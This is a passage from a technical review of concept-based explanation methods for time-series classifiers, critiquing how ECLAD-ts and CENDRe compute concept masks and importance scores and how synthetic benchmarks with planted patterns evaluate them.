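A Fourier transform of the whole recording can't show when a tone occurs. The short-time Fourier transform divides the series into overlapping windows and transforms each one separately, giving a value for each frequency in each window. The discrete wavelet transform splits the signal into frequency bands, each twice as wide as the one below it, and preserves timing within each band. CENDRe can use both transforms because they have exact inverses. Holzapfel and colleagues leave out the continuous wavelet transform because it has no exact inverse.

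They compared the views on an InceptionTime network that distinguishes tones at 70–75 Hz from tones at 170–175 Hz:

| View | Concept for the lower tones | Concept for the higher tones |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No readable pattern | No readable pattern |
| Fourier | Sharp peak in the correct band | Spread over many frequencies, and in the correct band for only one of the two recordings shown |
| Short-time Fourier | Correct band throughout the recording | Correct band in both recordings, at isolated moments |
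| Wavelet | Correct band, but coarse | Same timing, within a band from 100 to 200 Hz |

The isolated moments are unexpected, because the higher tones run through the whole recording. They possibly appear because each class has five tones with nearby frequencies and random phases. As these tones move in and out of phase, their sum grows louder and softer, and the network may respond mainly to the loud moments. The comparison consists of a few pictures, and Holzapfel and colleagues didn't test the two additional views quantitatively.

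A shorter window locates a tone more precisely in time but less precisely in frequency. In the test by Vielhaben and colleagues, windows spanning half the recording placed 80% of the relevance on the correct frequencies, while windows spanning a tenth of it placed only 36% there. The plain gradient stayed at 51% because it ignores the signal in the window. Someone who knows roughly how far apart the relevant frequencies are can choose the window length to match. The wavelet transform doesn't allow this choice within a band, so it couldn't separate tones at 125 Hz from tones at 170 Hz in these data.

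### Why a trough may disappear from the time mask

CENDRe's time mask keeps only positive gradients, which mark places where a higher signal would make the concept more present. A trough gets deeper as the signal falls, so its gradient can be negative exactly where the pattern is, and the mask then drops the pattern. Holzapfel and colleagues describe negative gradients as evidence against the concept, but this interpretation fails for troughs.

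In the toy example, multiplying the series by −1 turns the bump into a trough, and adding a layer in front of the network that multiplies by −1 again cancels the change. The activations, the clusters and the presence score stay the same, but every gradient with respect to the input changes sign. The values of about 0.09 and 0.03 become −0.09 and −0.03, so the mask is empty. An empty mask also removes the recording from the average that determines the concept's importance. The same could happen with real data if someone mounted an accelerometer upside down and trained the network on the reversed signal.

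Troughs don't always disappear. In ECG200, a dataset of heartbeats, one of CENDRe's concepts covers the main downward deflection. This can happen in at least two ways. A network may detect a trough by its edges, for example with the filter [1, −2, 1]. The gradient is then negative at the bottom but positive on both shoulders, and the moving average over five positions spreads the mask across the bottom. Or a trough may be deeper than is typical for its micro-centroid, in which case a higher signal would make the concept more present.

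CENDRe's benchmarks can't show how often the problem occurs because every shape planted in them (square, triangle or half-circle) points upwards. The ECLAD-ts paper used a dataset with an upward bump in one class and a downward bump in the other, which would be a suitable test. ECLAD-ts doesn't have this problem because its masks depend only on the nearest centroid.

Flipping the sign of the signal doesn't change the frequency mask either, because $u$, $v$ and their derivatives all change sign and the products stay the same. This also holds for the short-time Fourier transform, but not for wavelets. Wavelet coefficients can be negative, and CENDRe applies the same positive-only rule to their plain gradients as it does in the time domain.

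Multiplying the time gradient by the input would also solve the problem in the toy example. Both the bump and the trough would get a mask of about 0.03 at timesteps 4 and 5 and zero everywhere else, which matches the pattern exactly. This only works if the signal rests at zero. If a sensor normally reads 5 and dips to 4, the value stays positive and the trough drops out of the mask. Subtracting the resting level first would prevent this, but a concept that marks the undisturbed background would then lose its mask, because the input there would be zero.

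A simpler remedy is to show positive and negative gradients in two colours and let someone who knows the signal judge them. The argument here is based on the published formula, and CENDRe's code may treat signs differently. Users can test the code without retraining by reversing the sign of both the recordings and the network's input. If the masks change, the code has the same weakness.

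## Scoring how much a concept matters to the prediction

ECLAD-ts and CENDRe base a concept's importance score on how the logits respond to small changes in the input. This score doesn't directly measure how the prediction would change if the concept were missing, and can differ considerably from that change.

### Reducing the logits to one number

The original ECLAD score for images needed a separate evaluation of the network for every combination of concept and class. Posada-Moreno and colleagues extracted 20 concepts from a six-class network for glass-fibre textiles, so the original score would have needed 120 evaluations per image, or 216,000 for all 1,800 images. In their 2023 paper, they replaced it with a score that needs only one evaluation per image, regardless of the number of concepts and classes. ECLAD-ts uses a modified version of the new score.

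The saving comes from a function $g$ that reduces all the logits to one number, so one gradient calculation serves every concept:

$$g(y) = \|y\,\mathbf{1}^\top - \mathbf{1}\,y^\top\|_2.$$

Here $y$ is the column of logits and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The expression inside the bars is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the difference $y_i - y_j$. The function squares all entries, adds them up and takes the square root. Logits of 2 and 0 give the entries 0, 2, −2 and 0, so $g = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$. With two classes, $g$ is always $\sqrt{2}$ times the margin, the distance between the two logits. (The notation can also mean the table's largest singular value, but this differs only by a constant factor, which cancels in the final scores.)

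With more classes, $g$ is proportional to the standard deviation of the logits, so it measures their spread, not how clearly the top class wins. For example, if the logits are 4, 3 and −4 and a pattern raises the second to 3.5, the top class's lead halves from 1 to 0.5, but $g$ rises from 15.1 to 15.5 because the second logit is now further from the third. A concept that makes the decision closer can therefore get a positive score.

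### Summing the gradient over a concept

ECLAD-ts calculates the score in four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of $g$ with respect to every input value.
2. For each concept and channel, add up the gradient over the timesteps in the concept's mask.
3. Average these sums over all series that contain the concept.
4. Divide by the largest absolute average, so that all scores lie between −1 and 1.

For series $x$, concept $j$ and channel $p$, the sum in step 2 is

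$$r_{j,p}(x) = \sum_t m_j(x,t)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_{t,p}}.$$

In the toy example with two clusters, the bump's mask covers timesteps 3 to 6 and the flat signal's mask covers the rest. Suppose the gradient of $g$ is (0.1, −0.2, −0.1, 0.6, 0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.2).

| Concept | Gradients in its mask | Signed sum | Score | Absolute sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | −0.1, 0.6, 0.5, −0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
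| Flat signal | 0.1, −0.2, 0.1, −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.43 |

The 2023 score for images and the first time series version, which Holzapfel and colleagues published in 2024, both used absolute sums. ECLAD-ts introduced the signed sum, which is the rate at which $g$ changes when every marked timestep rises by the same small amount. Raising timesteps 3 to 6 by 0.01 would increase $g$ by about 0.008.

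Signed sums also suppress noise. If a concept covers 100 timesteps with gradients of magnitude 0.1 and random signs, the absolute sum is 10, but the signed sum is typically about 1. This makes a long stretch of background that the network doesn't use less likely to look important.

The published formula doesn't specify whether step 4 uses the largest value in each channel or across all channels. If it uses the largest value in each channel, even a channel that the network barely uses would have a concept with a score of 1 or −1, and scores from different channels wouldn't be comparable. CENDRe's formula avoids this by using the largest value over all classes, concepts and channels.

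### What a negative score means

Holzapfel and colleagues keep the sign to distinguish two kinds of concept. They interpret a score near 1 as a sign that the concept helps the network tell the classes apart, and a score near −1 as a sign that it brings the logits closer together and makes the model "less sure" about its output. They add that the score's sign has a visible effect in time series, although it may have gone unnoticed in images.

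This interpretation confuses the effect of a pattern with the effect of a higher signal. The two agree for an upward bump, which gets larger as the signal rises, but not for a downward bump, which gets smaller.

The problem appears even in a model with a single input $x$, whose logits are $x$ for class 0 and $-x$ for class 1. The margin is then $|2x|$. An upward bump, $x = 1$, gives class 0 with a margin of 2, and a downward bump, $x = -1$, gives class 1 with the same margin. Flattening either bump to zero reduces the margin to zero, so the model depends on both equally. However, the gradient of the margin is 2 at the upward bump and −2 at the downward one. ECLAD-ts would therefore score them 1 and −1, and the downward bump would wrongly count as a pattern that makes the model unsure.

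On the ECLAD-ts dataset with upward and downward bumps, a negative score may mean that a concept weakens the prediction, or only that its pattern points downwards.

Multiplying the gradient by the input resolves this case. The upward bump gets 2 × 1 = 2 and the downward bump gets (−2) × (−1) = 2. Each score equals the margin lost by flattening that bump. As with the masks, the input must be measured from the signal's resting level.

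### A score for each class in CENDRe

CENDRe drops $g$ and calculates a separate score for each class. Instead of adding up gradients inside a binary mask, it weights the gradient of the class's logit $y_c$ by the strength of the mask:

$$r_{c,k,p}(x) = \sum_t m_{k,p}(x,t)\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_{t,p}}.$$

As with the masks, the method averages this gradient over five noisy copies of the recording. It then averages $r$ over all recordings in which concept $k$ has a non-zero mask in channel $p$, and divides the result by the largest absolute average. For a frequency mask, it uses the logit's sensitivity to the logarithm of the power instead.

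In the CENDRe paper, Holzapfel and colleagues no longer treat a negative score as evidence of uncertainty. They write that the sign on its own "carries no meaning", and that opposite signs for different classes indicate that the concept pushes those classes apart. This reading is more cautious and fits the model with one input, where a higher signal raises one logit and lowers the other, whichever way the bump points.

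To rank concepts without choosing a class, CENDRe contrasts the class with the largest absolute score, $c^\star$, with the mean of the others:

$$I_{k,p} = \frac{1}{2}\left|\,I_{c^\star,k,p} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{c \ne c^\star} I_{c,k,p}\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of classes. Suppose a two-class network has a concept A with class scores of 0.8 and −0.6 and a concept B with scores of 1 and 1. Concept A gets ½ × |0.8 + 0.6| = 0.7, while concept B gets zero. This is reasonable, because raising both logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. B would look more important than A to someone who read only the individual class scores.

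The contrast is less stable with three or more classes. Class scores of 0.91, 0.90 and −0.90 give about 0.46, because the first class has the largest score and the other two cancel out. Scores of 0.90, 0.90 and −0.91 give about 0.91, because the third class is now compared with the other two. Changing two of the scores by 0.01 doubles the concept's importance, so it is better to look at the class scores as well when a network has more than two classes.

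The formula also multiplies two sensitivities, the concept's and the logit's. If two concepts affect the logits equally but one has a mask twice as strong, that concept scores twice as high. The mask's strength depends partly on how close the descriptors lie to their micro-centroids, which has nothing to do with the prediction. Dividing each mask by its total before calculating the score would remove this effect, but the published formula doesn't include that step.

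Troughs remain a problem because the average leaves out any trough that loses its mask. Keeping the mask's negative gradients when calculating the score would help. In a trough, both the presence and the logit of the class it supports may rise as the signal falls, so both gradients are negative and their product is positive. But if a trough is deeper than typical for its micro-centroid, its presence rises as the signal rises, and the product becomes negative, so the sign would still need care.

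### Patterns that gradients underrate

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the input, so it can miss the effect of removing a whole pattern when the response saturates. Suppose a bump of height $x$ adds $4\min(x, 1)$ to the margin, so that increasing the height beyond 1 has no effect. At a height of 2, the gradient and gradient × input are both zero, even though removing the bump would lower the margin by 4. These scores can therefore be lower for clear examples of a pattern than for weak ones.

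Signed sums can also miss a concept's importance when the network responds to shape instead of level. The filter [−1, 2, −1] with a bias of −1, applied to the bump (1, 4, 1), gave a logit of 5 and gradients of −1, 2 and −1. The gradients add up to zero because raising the whole bump by the same amount does not change the peak's height above its neighbours. If the other class's logit is fixed at zero, the entire margin comes from a concept that ECLAD-ts would score as unimportant. The sum is zero only if the mask covers the whole bump, and a mask with just the peak and one shoulder would give 1.

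Integrated Gradients handles both cases by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a flat signal, to the actual input, then multiplying that average by the total change in the input. For the saturated bump, the gradient is 4 over the first half of the path and zero over the second, so the average is 2. Multiplying by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 4. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) bases its concept scores for images on this method. The table shows the different scores for all four cases.

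| Pattern | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Margin lost by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward bump | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Downward bump | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Saturated bump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Peak with two shoulders | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Integrated Gradients matches the last column exactly here because the concept is the only part of the signal that differs from the baseline. In a real recording, the rest of the signal also changes along the path, so the two may differ. The method also needs several gradient calculations per recording, and some points along the path may not resemble any real signal.

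### Length, averaging and scaling

A concept that covers many timesteps can have a large summed gradient even when the gradient at each timestep is small. Ten timesteps with a gradient of 0.1 each add up to 1, while 100 timesteps with a gradient of 0.02 each add up to 2. Dividing by the number of timesteps gives means of 0.1 and 0.02, which reverses the ranking. The sum better measures a concept's total influence, while the mean better measures how strongly the network reacts to each part of it, so both are worth calculating.

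This affects one of the main results for ECLAD-ts. Holzapfel and colleagues trained networks to distinguish series with an inserted shape from series without one. In a ResNet18, the concept that marked the background scored highest, above the concepts for the shape. They conclude that the network has learned a shortcut and mostly detects whether the background is uninterrupted. That may be true, but the background is also much longer than the shape, and its length alone could explain its higher score.

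Some other attribution methods produce scores that are easier to add up. *Concept Relevance Propagation* distributes a prediction backwards through the network and keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) uses this conservation property to compare the importance of concepts in different regions of an image. Each region's sum is a share of a fixed total, whereas gradients have no fixed total.

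Averaging over recordings also hides differences between them. A concept with a sum of 1 in half the recordings and −1 in the other half has an average of zero. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) points out that the most important concepts for a class may not be the ones that matter in a particular image, especially a misclassified one. It therefore calculates importance for each image first, then counts how often each concept is the most important. ECLAD-ts and CENDRe also calculate a value for every recording before they average, so a user could make the same count with little extra work.

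Both methods average only over recordings where the concept is present. A concept found in five of 1,000 recordings can therefore score as high as one found in all of them. This helps users find rare shortcuts, but they should see the number of recordings that contain the concept next to its score.

The final division discards the absolute size of the effect. Sums of 0.8 and −0.2 give the same scores as sums of 0.0008 and −0.0002, so some concept always gets a score of 1 or −1, even in an untrained network. This makes it unsafe to compare scores between networks, or between extractions with different numbers of concepts. Reporting the sums before division would help, ideally relative to the typical margin.

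A concept that the network needs can also get a low score. Posada-Moreno and colleagues examined a network that sorted carbon-fibre images into folds, gaps and normal textile, and the concept for gaps scored only 0.14. Yet the network classified the test images perfectly, so it must have been able to tell gaps from normal textile, probably by using this concept. Gaps are small, which may be one reason for the low sum.

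### Sharing credit with Shapley values

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, score each concept in ConceptSHAP by its share of completeness, the measure of how much accuracy survives the bottleneck. They calculate the shares with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. If the concepts join one at a time in random order, a concept's Shapley value is the average amount by which completeness rises when it joins. For concept $i$ in a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, this is

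$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big],$$

where $\eta(S)$ is the completeness of the concepts in $S$. The scores add up to the completeness of the whole set.

Shapley values can also detect concepts that matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that calculates the exclusive or (XOR) of several independent yes/no concepts. With two concepts, the output is 1 if exactly one of them is present. Knowing only one concept doesn't help predict the output, so the completeness of either concept alone is zero, while the completeness of both together is 1. Yeh and colleagues argue that TCAV might miss such concepts because it assumes a first-order relationship between concept and output.

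Redundant concepts are harder to interpret. Suppose either the lift or the way the arm comes down is enough for a network to recognise a gun draw. The table compares this case with XOR.

| | Redundant concepts | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness with the first concept only | 1 | 0 |
| Completeness with the second concept only | 1 | 0 |
| Completeness with both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
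| Loss when one concept is missing | 0 | 1 |

Shapley values can be the same for a network that needs both of two concepts and a network that needs either one. If ten concepts carry the same information, each gets only 0.1 out of a total of 1, so a decisive cue can look minor because the extraction method found it ten times.

Holzapfel and colleagues say ConceptSHAP's scores didn't converge in their experiments partly because of redundancy between concepts and the approximation they used. Ten concepts have 1,024 subsets, and each subset needs a newly trained network to rebuild the activations, so they estimated the Shapley values from 20 random iterations. If each iteration draws one ordering of the concepts, and the concepts are fully redundant, only the first concept in each ordering gets any credit. With ten concepts, each has a 12% chance of never coming first and scoring zero. With 20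 concepts, the largest number they tried, the chance is 36%. Under these assumptions, equally useful concepts would get very different scores by chance.

### Removing a concept from the signal

A more direct check is to remove a concept from the recordings and measure how the prediction changes. Holzapfel and colleagues report no such test for ECLAD-ts, and their CENDRe paper doesn't report one either. A user could run it as follows:

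1. Select recordings that contain the concept, and note how far the predicted class's logit is ahead of the next one.
2. Replace the marked stretch, plus a few timesteps on either side in case the mask is too narrow.
3. Run the altered recordings through the network and measure the change in the lead.
4. Repeat with equally long stretches that don't contain the concept.

Step 4 is a control, because any alteration can disturb the network. The choice of replacement also matters. Suppose a sensor rests at 5 and a bump takes it through 6, 9 and 6. With the filter [−1, 2, −1], a bias of −1 and the ReLU as before, the activations add up to 5. Replacing the three values with zeros creates a sudden drop and rise, with an activation of 4 at each edge, so the logit increases to 8. This result alone would suggest that the bump counted against the class. Replacing the three values with the resting value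 of 5 correctly lowers the logit to zero.

In real recordings, a straight line between the ends of the stretch is often less abrupt than zeros, but it may still look unnatural. The same stretch from a similar recording without the concept, shifted to match at the edges, can be used instead. The result is more credible if several reasonable replacements give similar changes in the prediction.

For tones, the user can also use CENDRe's frequency masks to transform the recording to the frequency domain, reduce the power in the marked band to its usual level in other recordings, and transform the result back. This avoids sharp edges at the borders of a time window but changes the whole recording.

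Removal has the same difficulty with redundancy as leaving out one concept in ConceptSHAP. If either the lift or the overshoot is enough for the prediction, removing only one changes little, so the user should also remove likely substitutes together. Background concepts need a different test, because nothing natural can replace the whole background. In the possible shortcut described above, removing the planted shape wouldn't show whether the network detects the shape or the interruption it causes, because the prediction should change in both cases. Inserting a different shape into a series without one would be more informative. If the network then predicts the planted shape's class, it probably responds to any interruption.

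Oublal and colleagues ran a removal test for TimeSAE. They switched off features in the sparse autoencoder, decoded the result and measured the change in output. The decoder produces a complete series, so the test avoids simply cutting out part of the signal. But the features come from the autoencoder, so the test doesn't measure the importance of clusters in the classifier's own activations.

### Changing components until the class changes

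A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would give a different prediction. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptCF*, generate such explanations for time series by changing whole components of the signal. In one version, they split a series into six components: its linear trend, its mean, its scale, its slow movements, its fast movements and the changing strength of the fast movements. The components recombine exactly, so every change gives a complete new series.

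The search begins with the most similar training series from a different class. A genetic algorithm then produces many variants, keeps the best and combines them. It replaces a component that runs over time with one from a real training series instead of changing single points. The best variants get a confident prediction for the new class, stay close to the original, alter few components and look plausible. For plausibility, the method uses an autoencoder trained on ordinary series and checks whether the altered series is harder to reconstruct than the original. (The printed formula takes the minimum of zero and the increase in error, which would never penalise an implausible series. The reported values are positive, so it was probably meant to be the maximum.)

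In one example, a convolutional network classified an accelerometer recording as walking. ConceptCF found that the prediction would change to sitting if the movement had a smaller scale and a shifted mean, which corresponds to a different sensor orientation. On GunPoint, ConceptCF altered an average of 33% of the six components, or about two.

It is hard to keep altered signals natural. The plausibility results give the increase in reconstruction error as a fraction of the largest error in the training data. On the heartbeat dataset ECG200, ConceptCF averaged 0.62. Two methods that replace stretches of the signal scored 0.74 (Native Guide) and 1.30 (Sub-SpaCE), so the way of choosing a replacement makes a considerable difference. Glacier, which makes its changes inside an autoencoder, scored lowest, at 0.52. Even that is a substantial increase, and a plausibility term in the search doesn't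 guarantee a natural signal.

ConceptCF supplies only part of the missing check. It measures actual changes in the prediction rather than gradients, and Jutte and colleagues used the same three-layer convolutional design by Wang and colleagues that produces class activation maps. However, its concepts come from splitting up the signal and may not match anything the network encodes separately. It can show that the scale of a GunPoint movement matters, but it can't remove the overshoot and leave the lift unchanged. It also searches for any combination of changes that gives a different class, so it doesn't measure the effect of one chosen concept. The search always finds a different class because it starts from a series that already has one.

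Jutte and colleagues suggest localised patterns as a future extension. A user could already adapt their approach to test the effect of removing a concept. The user would replace the part of the series under the concept's mask with a stretch from a similar training series, discard results that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, and measure how much the margin changes for the rest.

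## Testing the extracted concepts against planted patterns

Removing a concept shows whether it affects the prediction, but not whether its mask is in the right place or whether the extraction missed other patterns. Checking either would require a list of the patterns the network uses. Engineers can read every weight and activation, but these aren't labeled with the patterns they encode, so there is no direct ground truth to compare a method with.

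According to Posada-Moreno and colleagues, researchers had tested extraction methods for images in three main ways. Some judged the concepts by eye, some asked study participants whether the concepts made sense, and some compared the concepts with labels for the attributes in each image. Comparing concepts with labels gives a numerical score, but a concept that marks the water behind every waterbird would agree perfectly with the label "bird".

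### Planted patterns as a stand-in

Posada-Moreno and colleagues built images from parts they call primitives, each with a mask marking its position. In one of their six datasets, the letters A and B determine the class, while other elements are equally common in both classes. A network that classifies such images accurately must use at least some of the primitives that separate the classes. A good extraction method should therefore find concepts where those primitives are and give them high importance scores.

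Real data rarely come with such masks. For images, *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a cheaper check, which needs only the centre point $p_j$ of each important area. If $\Omega_j$ is the region that belongs to concept $j$, the score for the $l$ most important concepts is the share that contain the right point:

$$\rho_l = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}[\,p_j \in \Omega_j\,].$$

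For GunPoint, an engineer could mark the peak of each overshoot. However, a concept that covers the whole recording would contain every marked peak and get a perfect score.

Primitives are an imperfect stand-in for the concepts a network has learned, because an accurate network may use only some of them. A network that detects squares and otherwise outputs "triangle" can separate the two perfectly without encoding triangles. A method that finds no triangle concept in this network is correct but gets a lower score. In the ECLAD-ts paper, Holzapfel and colleagues argue that with $N$ classes and $N$ primitives, a network needs concepts for at least $N-1$ of the primitives.

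Even that minimum assumes that the network recognises each pattern separately. For example, the planted patterns could be a square, a half-circle and a triangle, each 40 timesteps long and one unit high. Without noise, the steepest rise between neighbouring timesteps is 1 for the square, about 0.3 for the half-circle and 0.05 for the triangle. A network could distinguish all three by this quantity alone. A low score can therefore mean that the method failed or that the network learned something other than the separate patterns, and repeating the test on many networks doesn't fully separate these explanations.

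### The ECLAD-ts study

Holzapfel and colleagues created three datasets for ECLAD-ts:

| Dataset | Channels | Background | What determines the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntheticL2 | 1 | Square wave with white noise | A planted shape in class 0, no shape in class 1 |
| SyntheticL4 | 1 | Sine wave with Gaussian noise | An upward bump in class 0, a downward bump in class 1 |
| SyntheticLm | 2 | Sine wave in one channel, random polynomial in the other, noise in both | A pattern in the first channel (class 0), a pattern in the second channel (class 1), or neither (class 2) |

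The experiments used InceptionTime, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, each trained with ten random seeds, for a total of 30 networks per dataset. All the networks reached 100% validation accuracy. ECLAD-ts was compared with ECLAD, ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION. Results were pooled over five settings for the number of concepts, giving 150 extractions per method and dataset.

Their two scores are representation correctness (RC) and importance correctness (IC). Both rely on a distance $\mathrm{DST}$ that compares the mask of a concept with the mask of a primitive in both directions. A concept counts as aligned if its distance to an important primitive is below 20% of the largest possible distance. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of aligned concepts, $\mathcal{U}$ the set of all others, and $p(j)$ the primitive closest to concept $j$, then

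$$\mathrm{RC} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{A}} \mathrm{DST}(p(j), j), \qquad \mathrm{IC} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{j\in\mathcal{A}} I_j - \operatorname{mean}_{j\in\mathcal{U}} I_j}{\max_j I_j}.$$

An RC of 0 means the aligned concepts match their primitives exactly. A high IC means the aligned concepts have higher importance scores than the other concepts.

If no concept is aligned, Holzapfel and colleagues set RC to −0.2, which they describe as 40% of the maximum penalty. The maximum must then be 0.5, and if the threshold uses the same scale, aligned concepts have distances of at most 0.1. In that case, RC is either between −0.1 and 0 or exactly −0.2. An average of −0.1 could mean mediocre alignment in every run, or perfect alignment in half the runs and none in the other half.

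The threshold can also make a worse extraction look better. Two aligned concepts with distances of 0.02 and 0.09 give an RC of −0.055. If the second distance grows to 0.11, that concept no longer counts and RC improves to −0.02.

On SyntheticL2, ECLAD-ts and ECLAD had similar RC values and did better overall than ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION. ConceptSHAP did well only on InceptionTime, where its masks often covered entire series of one class. These masks matched a primitive because Holzapfel and colleagues also counted the uninterrupted background as a primitive. On SyntheticL4, ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION always scored −0.2. On SyntheticLm, only ECLAD-ts had any aligned concepts.

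ECLAD-ts's score on SyntheticLm doesn't show that the method identified the right channel. ECLAD-ts finds the same clusters as ECLAD but makes single-channel copies of each mask. One copy is always in the right channel, and RC ignores the others if they aren't aligned. Identifying the channel depends on the importance scores.

ECLAD-ts had the highest mean IC on all three datasets, although the means were close together on SyntheticL2.

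### Background or shape in SyntheticL2

The possible shortcut discussed above comes from SyntheticL2, where a ResNet18's background concept scored higher than its two concepts for the planted shape. Holzapfel and colleagues report that in every model, the most important concept seemed to relate to the background.

The other methods also pointed to the background, but this adds little evidence that the classifier used a shortcut. ECLAD also sums gradients, so it has the same bias towards long stretches. In this study, MultiVISION scored a concept by its frequency within a class, which favours anything that fills most of a series. ConceptSHAP's scores were too unstable to be strong evidence.

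The dataset can't show which cue the network uses, because every series has either the planted shape or an uninterrupted background, and a network that uses either cue reaches 100% accuracy. The cues would give different answers only on a series with some other shape, as in the insertion test suggested above. Putting such a series in class 0 is correct if the task is to detect any disturbance, but if the task is to recognise one particular shape, it means the network has learned a shortcut.

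The extraction puts the background and the shape in separate clusters, which shows that the network encodes them differently. This finding doesn't depend on the disputed importance scores.

### The CENDRe datasets

For CENDRe, Holzapfel and colleagues created 27 two-class datasets in four families. Each has 1,000 series of 400 timesteps.

| Family | Datasets | Planted patterns | Networks per dataset |
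|---|---|---|---|
| Local shapes | 9 | Square, triangle or half-circle | 33 |
| Frequency bands | 6 | Tones at 70–75, 125–130 or 170–175 Hz | 33 |
| Two-channel shapes | 6 | Shapes in a fixed or random channel | 9 |
| Shapes with a distractor | 6 | Two class shapes and a third shape | 9 |

The 33 networks come from three architectures with 11 seeds each, while the smaller families use three seeds.

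The local shapes are 40 timesteps long and appear at random positions on slow sine waves with noise. In three datasets, each class has its own shape. In another three, one class has a shape and the other has only the background. In the last three, each series in one class has one of two shapes, chosen at random, and the other class has only the background. These last three datasets test whether a method can handle a class defined by either of two shapes.

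In three of the frequency datasets, each class contains a different band. The other three also add the unused band to half the series in each class, so it is prominent but doesn't help distinguish the classes. There are no two-channel frequency datasets because a network trained on them might learn shapes in the slow background waves instead of the intended bands. Holzapfel and colleagues say that such tests are informative only when the data make a network's behaviour predictable, and that this assumption is doubtful even for the simpler datasets.

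In the distractor datasets, the third shape appears in 40%, 50% or 60% of one class and 60%, 50% or 40% of the other. A network that used only this shape would be right at most 60% of the time, while the class shapes allow perfect accuracy. The distractor is therefore a much weaker cue than the spike that Ibarra and colleagues added to every training recording of one class in GunPoint.

### Scores without a threshold

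The CENDRe study replaces RC and IC with versions that don't need a threshold. They start from relevance mass accuracy (RMA), the share of a concept's mask that falls inside a primitive. If $u$ is the concept's mask and $v$ the primitive's, which is 1 inside the pattern and 0 elsewhere, then

$$\mathrm{RMA}(u,v) = \frac{\sum_{t} \mathrm{ReLU}(u_t)\,v_t}{\sum_{t} \mathrm{ReLU}(u_t) + \varepsilon},$$

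where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. If a mask has values of 3 inside a square and 1 outside it in total, its RMA is 0.75. For frequency masks, the sum runs over frequencies instead of timesteps.

The alignment $A_{p,k,\mathrm{ch}}$ between primitive $p$ and concept $k$ in channel $\mathrm{ch}$ is the average RMA over the dataset. With $n_p$ primitives and $D$ channels, soft representation correctness and soft importance correctness are

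$$\mathrm{sRC} = \frac{1}{n_p D}\sum_p \max_k \sum_{\mathrm{ch}} A_{p,k,\mathrm{ch}}, \qquad \mathrm{sIC} = \frac{\sum_{k,\mathrm{ch}} \big(\max_p A_{p,k,\mathrm{ch}}\big)\, I_{k,\mathrm{ch}}}{\sum_{k,\mathrm{ch}} |I_{k,\mathrm{ch}}|}.$$

sRC is the average match between each primitive and its best matching concept. sIC is the average match between each concept and its best matching primitive, with more weight given to concepts with high importance.

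RMA measures precision but not recall. A mask on one corner of a square scores a perfect 1, although it misses most of the shape. Holzapfel and colleagues chose RMA partly because a network may use only part of a primitive. *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (2020), an earlier study of masks for image concepts, reported precision, recall and intersection over union separately. Its best method had an average recall of 68% over ten concepts in synthetic images, compared with 38% and 36% for two gradient-based variants. Recall would be a useful addition to the CENDRe results, as long as readers don't treat low recall as an error when the network uses only part of a shape.

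### The comparative results

The table contains the averages for local shapes. Each average covers 297 runs, except the HDBSCAN averages, which leave out 11 runs that returned no concepts.

| Method | sRC | sIC |
|---|---|---|
| ECLAD-ts | 0.741 | 0.556 |
| CENDRe with k-means | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| CENDRe with silhouette (default) | 0.651 | 0.792 |
| CENDRe with HDBSCAN | 0.633 | 0.858 |
| MultiVISION | 0.525 | 0.722 |

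ECLAD-ts has the highest sRC on all nine datasets but the lowest average sIC, below even MultiVISION. The HDBSCAN variant has the highest sIC on all nine.

Part of ECLAD-ts's lead on sRC comes from using the number of concepts $K$ that gives it the highest sRC. CENDRe's k-means variant has the same advantage, and against it the lead falls from 0.090 to 0.037. In tests on matched runs, this smaller lead was clear only on InceptionTime, not on ResNet18 (p = 0.10) or DenseNet121 (p = 0.71).

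Holzapfel and colleagues also suggest that the default variant's sRC is lower because the network uses only part of each shape and CENDRe marks only that part, while ECLAD-ts covers the whole shape. This can't explain the difference by itself, because RMA penalises a mask only if it extends beyond the primitive or is empty, not if it leaves out part of the primitive.

CENDRe's masks are likely to extend somewhat beyond the planted patterns, since the method emphasises the edges of shapes. In the toy example with the two-timestep bump, at most a quarter of CENDRe's mask lies on the bump, compared with half for ECLAD-ts.

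Only the CENDRe variants can be compared on frequency bands. The default has an sRC of 0.510 and an sIC of 0.792, and the k-means variant has 0.571 and 0.701. The ranking on the two smaller families is similar to the ranking on local shapes.

Most of these differences aren't due to chance. Of 78 pairwise tests over the two main families, 65 gave p-values below 0.01 after correction for multiple testing. But these tests show only that the scores differ consistently, not that a higher score means a better explanation.

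### What an uninformative mask would score

A mask spread evenly over the series gives no information about where a pattern is. Neither paper reports what such a mask would score, but readers can calculate it from the formulas and datasets.

The result depends on how the CENDRe study treats the absence of a pattern. A network can learn "no square" as easily as "square", so Holzapfel and colleagues also count each pattern's absence as a primitive. The mask for an absence covers every timestep outside the pattern, which is 360 of 400 timesteps in a series with a square and all 400 in a series without one.

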